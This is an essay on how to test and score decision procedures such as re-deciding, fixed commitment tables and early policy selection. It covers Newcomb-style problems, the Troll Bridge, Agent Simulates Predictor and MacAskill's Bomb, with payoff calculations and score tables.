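An agent does worse for discovering something about itself in the Troll Bridge problem, but does better for discovering something about the world in the hitchhiker problem with the car repair. A procedure can do well on one and fail the other, so a tester needs several problems, each of which can reveal a fault that the others don't.

### What the set has to include

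Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only in situations that the agents' beliefs describe accurately. They argue that an agent's moves in chess reveal little about how well it decides if it thinks it is playing checkers. They also study idealised agents, because they expect limited ones to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses.

Neither simplification suits an agent that grows more capable, because its early beliefs will be wrong about some things and its results can reverse as its computing power changes. For example, an updateful evidential agent gets $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is far stronger than it is, but only $1,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor, where it can work out the prediction before choosing.

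A tester should therefore use predictors both weaker and stronger than the agent, by varying amounts. An agent that chooses its program at step 100 gets the million from a predictor that runs for 500 steps or for ten million, but only $1,000 from one that runs for 80. Testing only with strong predictors would miss this difference. The tests should also vary whether the predictor can foresee the agent's random experiments, since Bell and colleagues showed that learners can settle on the worst policy when it can't.

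Some tests have to start the agent with bad beliefs, and the tester should run each problem from several priors because the choice of prior can determine the result. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent certain that it will one-box cannot evaluate two-boxing, because it would have to condition on something with probability zero, so it one-boxes. Likewise, if it starts out certain that it will two-box, it two-boxes.

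The biased coin that Demski and colleagues describe lets an agent recover from a poor first estimate, but it recovers by watching tosses, and a fixed table can list those in advance. To test recovery by thinking, a tester can replace the tosses with a calculation. Suppose Omega uses a distant term of a sequence that a known program generates. The early agent thinks that either 5% or 95% of the terms are odd, with equal probability. Later it can work out which, and only after that can it work out the term. Omega asks for $10 on odd, pays $100 on even to an agent that would have paid on odd, and holds the percentage fixed when it imagines the other parity. The two policies worth comparing are:

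`always pay: 0.5 × $94.50 + 0.5 × (−$4.50) = $45`

`pay only if 5% of terms are odd: 0.5 × $94.50 = $47.25`

The extra $2.25 comes entirely from the later calculation. If no problem in the set offered a gain of this kind, an agent that ignored everything it worked out could get full marks.

The tester also has to repeat each problem as the agent grows. Suppose f is the cube root of n, the predictor runs for 500 steps, and the agent finds the Troll Bridge argument at step 1,000. The agent passes both tests at problem 100 million, where it chooses its program at step 464, but fails both at problem one billion, where it chooses at step 1,000.

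### When a problem is fair

A test should score an agent on what it does, not on how it reasons. The fair worlds of the tiling theorems meet the same standard, which Demski and colleagues trace to Yudkowsky.

The standard excludes more or fewer problems depending on what counts as something the agent does. If only actions it has already performed count, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Newcomb's problem becomes fair if we also count what the agent will do in the situation it actually meets. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes a still wider class of problems, in which the payoff may depend on how the agent would respond to any input, including inputs it never receives. Omega's game is fair only under this widest class, because the prize on tails depends on how the agent would respond to heads.

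Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit even there, as Chris Leong explained in his LessWrong question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* The predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. Suppose two agents both one-box, one by running a single line of code and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. If the predictor leaves box B empty when in doubt, the first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing for the same choice.

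One commenter had defined three roughly equivalent fair classes for UDT: single-player game trees, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't translate into any of them, and the commenter had found no fair class for ordinary programs.

Wei Dai thought the problem might be solvable, so he questioned the point of defining a class that excludes it. He preferred to look for the procedure with the best tradeoffs across the problems agents will actually face. Leong's intuition was that an agent that does well on this problem must do badly on others. Dai replied that a procedure could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. That works only if the agent can identify the problem before it works out the forecast. An agent whose beliefs become sensible at step 100 cannot do that against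 the 80-step predictor.

Another answer is to make the problem fair by repeating it. If the predictor is a logical inductor that can study all the earlier rounds, it eventually learns any regular behavior, whatever code produces it. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty for the first 20 rounds, until it learns that the slow one-boxer takes one box, and fills it in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds, that agent averages $980,000 per round. But repetition gives even an updateful agent a reason to one-box, because the agent can build a reputation. To prevent this, the tester should have the agent value only the money in the current round.

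For a designer, it matters more whether the agent could have earned the payoff by adopting a different rule. No rule helps an agent whose theory the "mind police" have condemned, but a short early rule does help in Agent Simulates Predictor. That second problem therefore belongs in the set if the agent is likely to deal with weaker parties that try to predict it. Barnett notes that someone choosing what to program into an AI system may dismiss a problem because it won't arise in practice, whereas someone seeking an ideal theory of rationality may not.

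The tester should also check what the predictor responds to. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill imagines a predictor that bases its forecast only on whether the agent is Scottish or English, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. If a Scottish agent changes its rule, the forecast stays the same, so two-boxing earns it another $1,000. A problem like this makes a good control because it detects a procedure that one-boxes whenever a predictor is mentioned.

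### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill's main example is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because a simulation of the agent had taken the right-hand box. If the simulation had taken the left-hand box, she would have put nothing in it. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

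Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. MacAskill considers this absurd, because the agent knows exactly what the outcome of each choice will be. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent with no uncertainty should take the option with the highest payoff.

If D is the loss from burning to death, in dollars, the policies cost:

`take the left-hand box even if it holds a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D`

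`take the right-hand box if the other holds a bomb: about $100`

Under the prior, the first policy is better unless D exceeds $10²⁶. This assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, which, as a commenter noted, MacAskill's wording leaves open. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, an agent can plan to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left-hand one contains a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves the left-hand box empty, and the agent pays $100 only when the predictor errs. On that reading, an updateless agent that sees a bomb takes the right-hand box, as MacAskill wants. Schmied's version removes the ambiguity: both boxes are transparent, and the predictor predicts what the agent does on seeing a bomb in the left-hand box.

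MacAskill also objects to how defenders of functional decision theory compare it with its rivals. They claim that it earns the most in fair problems, but they haven't defined that class, and he thinks their verdicts on the classic cases beg the question. A causal theorist also says that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, but calculates it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares had made a similar complaint about their opponents' favorite argument, that two-boxing "dominates" because it brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. They replied that every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle the dispute. They proposed comparing the utility that agents achieve in practice, but MacAskill objects that this isn't neutral either.

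Demski answered that agents should be scored by expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. In his view, whoever states a problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and then score them across all the outcomes of that process. If 10²⁴ agents of each kind go through Bomb, about one of those willing to take the left-hand box burns to death, while those who take the right-hand box pay a total of $10²⁶. Demski compared the one who burns to a gambler who had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, lost, and then called the bet irrational. He added that the rival theories' claims are not symmetrical, because causal and evidential agents would often choose functional decision theory for their own later problems.

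MacAskill doubted that the prior is the right standard, because a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but prefers hummus after tasting both should choose hummus. Demski replied that the prior recommends this too. If the person was initially 60% sure of preferring avocado, a policy of always choosing avocado is right 60% of the time, while a policy of tasting both and choosing whichever tastes better is always right.

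MacAskill himself distinguishes between which act is rational and which procedure an agent should run. He expects the second question to have a messy answer that depends on the agent's world and computing resources. A tester compares procedures, so Demski's scoring method is the appropriate one, but the scores still depend on the probabilities built into the problem.

Those probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone plants the bomb regardless of the prediction, and the agent values its life at $10 million. A policy of taking the left-hand box then costs $10,000 on average instead of almost nothing, and the right-hand box is better once that chance exceeds 1 in 100,000. An early agent that never considered this possibility will choose wrongly. Bomb is more useful as a test of growth if the later agent can discover the possibility and the tester records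 whether the agent's decision rule lets it respond.

### The tests side by side

The table includes the problem most similar to Bomb, a game of Chicken in which some drivers are "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice does. Its payoffs are easier to compare than Bomb's.

| Test | What grows | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Nothing | The agent treats the forecast as depending on its choice | Whether it keeps a plan after learning more |
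| **Hitchhiker** | Knowledge of observable facts | It keeps a promise once it has the benefit | Whether later computation helps it |
| **Omega with a coin** | Knowledge of observable facts | It gives up money for a prize in another branch | Whether it does so when it can calculate the result |
| **Termite letter** | Knowledge of observable facts | It doesn't pay merely to receive good news | Whether it is updateless, since causal agents pass too |
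| **Digit machine** | Computing time | It uses what it works out | Whether it can keep a commitment |
| **Hitchhiker with a repair** | Computing time and ideas | It keeps a promise and finds a cheaper way to do so | Whether a cleverer successor would find an excuse |
| **Omega with a digit of π** | Computing time | It keeps a commitment after calculating the result | Whether it manages this with easier digits |
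| **Agent Simulates Predictor** | Computing time, beyond the predictor's | It stays predictable to a weaker party | Whether it can use its extra power elsewhere |
| **Omega with an unknown percentage** | Computing time | It corrects a poor estimate and keeps the commitment | Whether it can tell what Omega holds fixed |
| **Crazy drivers** | Ideas | It revises a plan that overlooked a possibility | Whether others can exploit the revision |
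| **Troll Bridge** | Ability to reason about itself | A proof about itself doesn't scare it off a good action | Whether its remedy is safe in other problems |

### Scoring three procedures

The first procedure re-decides with current beliefs and reasons evidentially. The second is a fixed table, in which the early agent lists one action for each outside observation and has no entries for the results of calculations. The third is policy selection, where the early agent chooses a rule at step f(n) and the rule can consult later beliefs. We assume that the early agent understands the payoffs and considers any parity it hasn't computed equally likely to be even or odd, except where a test gives it bad beliefs. Predictors make no mistakes unless the problem makes them too weak to predict reliably, and the scores exclude the small loss from exploration.

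All three procedures one-box in Newcomb's problem. In the hitchhiker problem, re-deciding fails because the driver foresees that the agent won't pay. If the rescue is worth $10,000 and the fare is $100, the other two procedures gain $9,900 each.

No version of these two problems with different sums would separate the table from the rule. The early agent already knows the best response, and nothing it calculates later will change it. A rule that consulted later beliefs and sometimes chose differently could only lower the average. If it one-boxed with probability q against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it would earn:

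`q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × $11,000`

This is never more than the $990,000 that a table with the single entry "one-box" earns. Likewise, a hitchhiker who pays with probability q gains q × $9,900 on average, which is at most $9,900. The same reasoning applies to Omega's coin, where both procedures commit to paying and have an expected gain of $45, and to the termite letter, where both refuse to pay. The re-deciding agent refuses to pay Omega but pays the letter writer.

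The digit machine does separate them. The re-deciding agent computes the digit and earns $1, while the table contains only a guess, worth 50 cents. The rule "name whichever parity I come to believe in" also earns $1, but the early agent adopts it only if f(n) is late enough for the agent to have learned to trust its later beliefs. With the repair, an agent using the table can promise only cash, and the rule gains another $80 if the early agent words it tightly enough. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that rules about a few key beliefs can capture much of the benefit, but it leaves open what a sensible set of rules would contain.

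When Omega uses a digit of π, the re-deciding agent calculates that the digit is odd and refuses to pay. The table's entry is "pay", so an agent that follows it earns the full $45. The rule does as well if the agent chooses the rule before learning the digit. In Agent Simulates Predictor, even a weak predictor can read a table whose only entry is "one-box", while the rule's result again depends on f. In the problem with the unknown percentage, the table has no entry for the calculation and earns $45. The rule could earn $47.25, but Demski and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to make an agent reliably treat its calculations as the rule requires.

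Suppose crazy drivers make up 20% of the drivers Alice meets, and her early self assigned them zero probability. If she re-decides at each meeting, she yields every time and loses 1. If she follows a table that never yields, she loses 10 in a fifth of her meetings, an average of 2. If she follows a rule that lets her reconsider when she thinks of something new, she loses 1 only in the meetings with crazy drivers, an average of 0.2. But if normal drivers exploit that rule by going straight to make her think of crazy ones, she loses 1 every time. Nobody has shown that policy selection would choose such a rule, and without it she would lose an average of 2, as with the table.

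In the Troll Bridge problem, the fixed table lists "cross" and keeps earning 10. The other two procedures earn 10 until they find the argument against crossing, and 5 after that.

In the table of scores, (f) marks results that depend on when the agent chooses its rule, and (u) marks those that rest on an unproved step.

| Test | Re-decide | Fixed table | Early rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
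| **Hitchhiker** | $0 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| **Omega with a coin** | $0 | $45 | $45 |
| **Termite letter** | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Digit machine** | $1 | $0.50 | $1 (f) |
| **Hitchhiker with a repair** | $0 | $9,900 | $9,980 if worded tightly |
| **Omega with a digit of π** | $0 | $45 | $45 (f) |
| **Agent Simulates Predictor** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 (f) |
| **Omega with an unknown percentage** | $0 | $45 | $47.25 (f, u) |
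| **Crazy drivers** | −1 | −2 | −0.2 to −2 (u) |
| **Troll Bridge** | 10, later 5 (u) | 10 | 10, later 5 (f, u) |

### Reading the scores

It is better to compare each score with the best that any policy could have earned in the same test, then weight the tests by how often the agent is likely to meet such situations. Adding up the columns would be a mistake because the totals would reflect little more than the dollar amounts that philosophers chose for their examples. Across the tests with dollar payoffs, the early rule gains at most $82.75 more than the fixed table, but it loses $999,000 if it chooses too late just once in Agent Simulates Predictor.

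The fixed table does well partly because the tests are short. Only the crazy drivers put it in a situation that its author failed to list. The table gets perfect scores on Omega's digit and Agent Simulates Predictor, so a designer who tuned a procedure only on those two tests would be rewarding the procedure for learning nothing.

When an early rule fails, the tester can change f and rerun the test to learn more. In Agent Simulates Predictor at problem one million, with a 500-step predictor, changing f from the square root of n to the cube root turns a failure into a pass, so the agent had been choosing too late. With an 80-step predictor, both choices of f fail. If f has the agent choose at step 50, it chooses before the forecast, but its beliefs are then so poor that it may one-box from one starting prior and two-box from another. Erratic results like these mean that the agent is choosing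 too early, while consistent two-boxing suggests that it already knows the forecast. If changing f only moves the agent between erratic results and consistent two-boxing, there is probably no good moment for it to choose, and the designer needs a different procedure.
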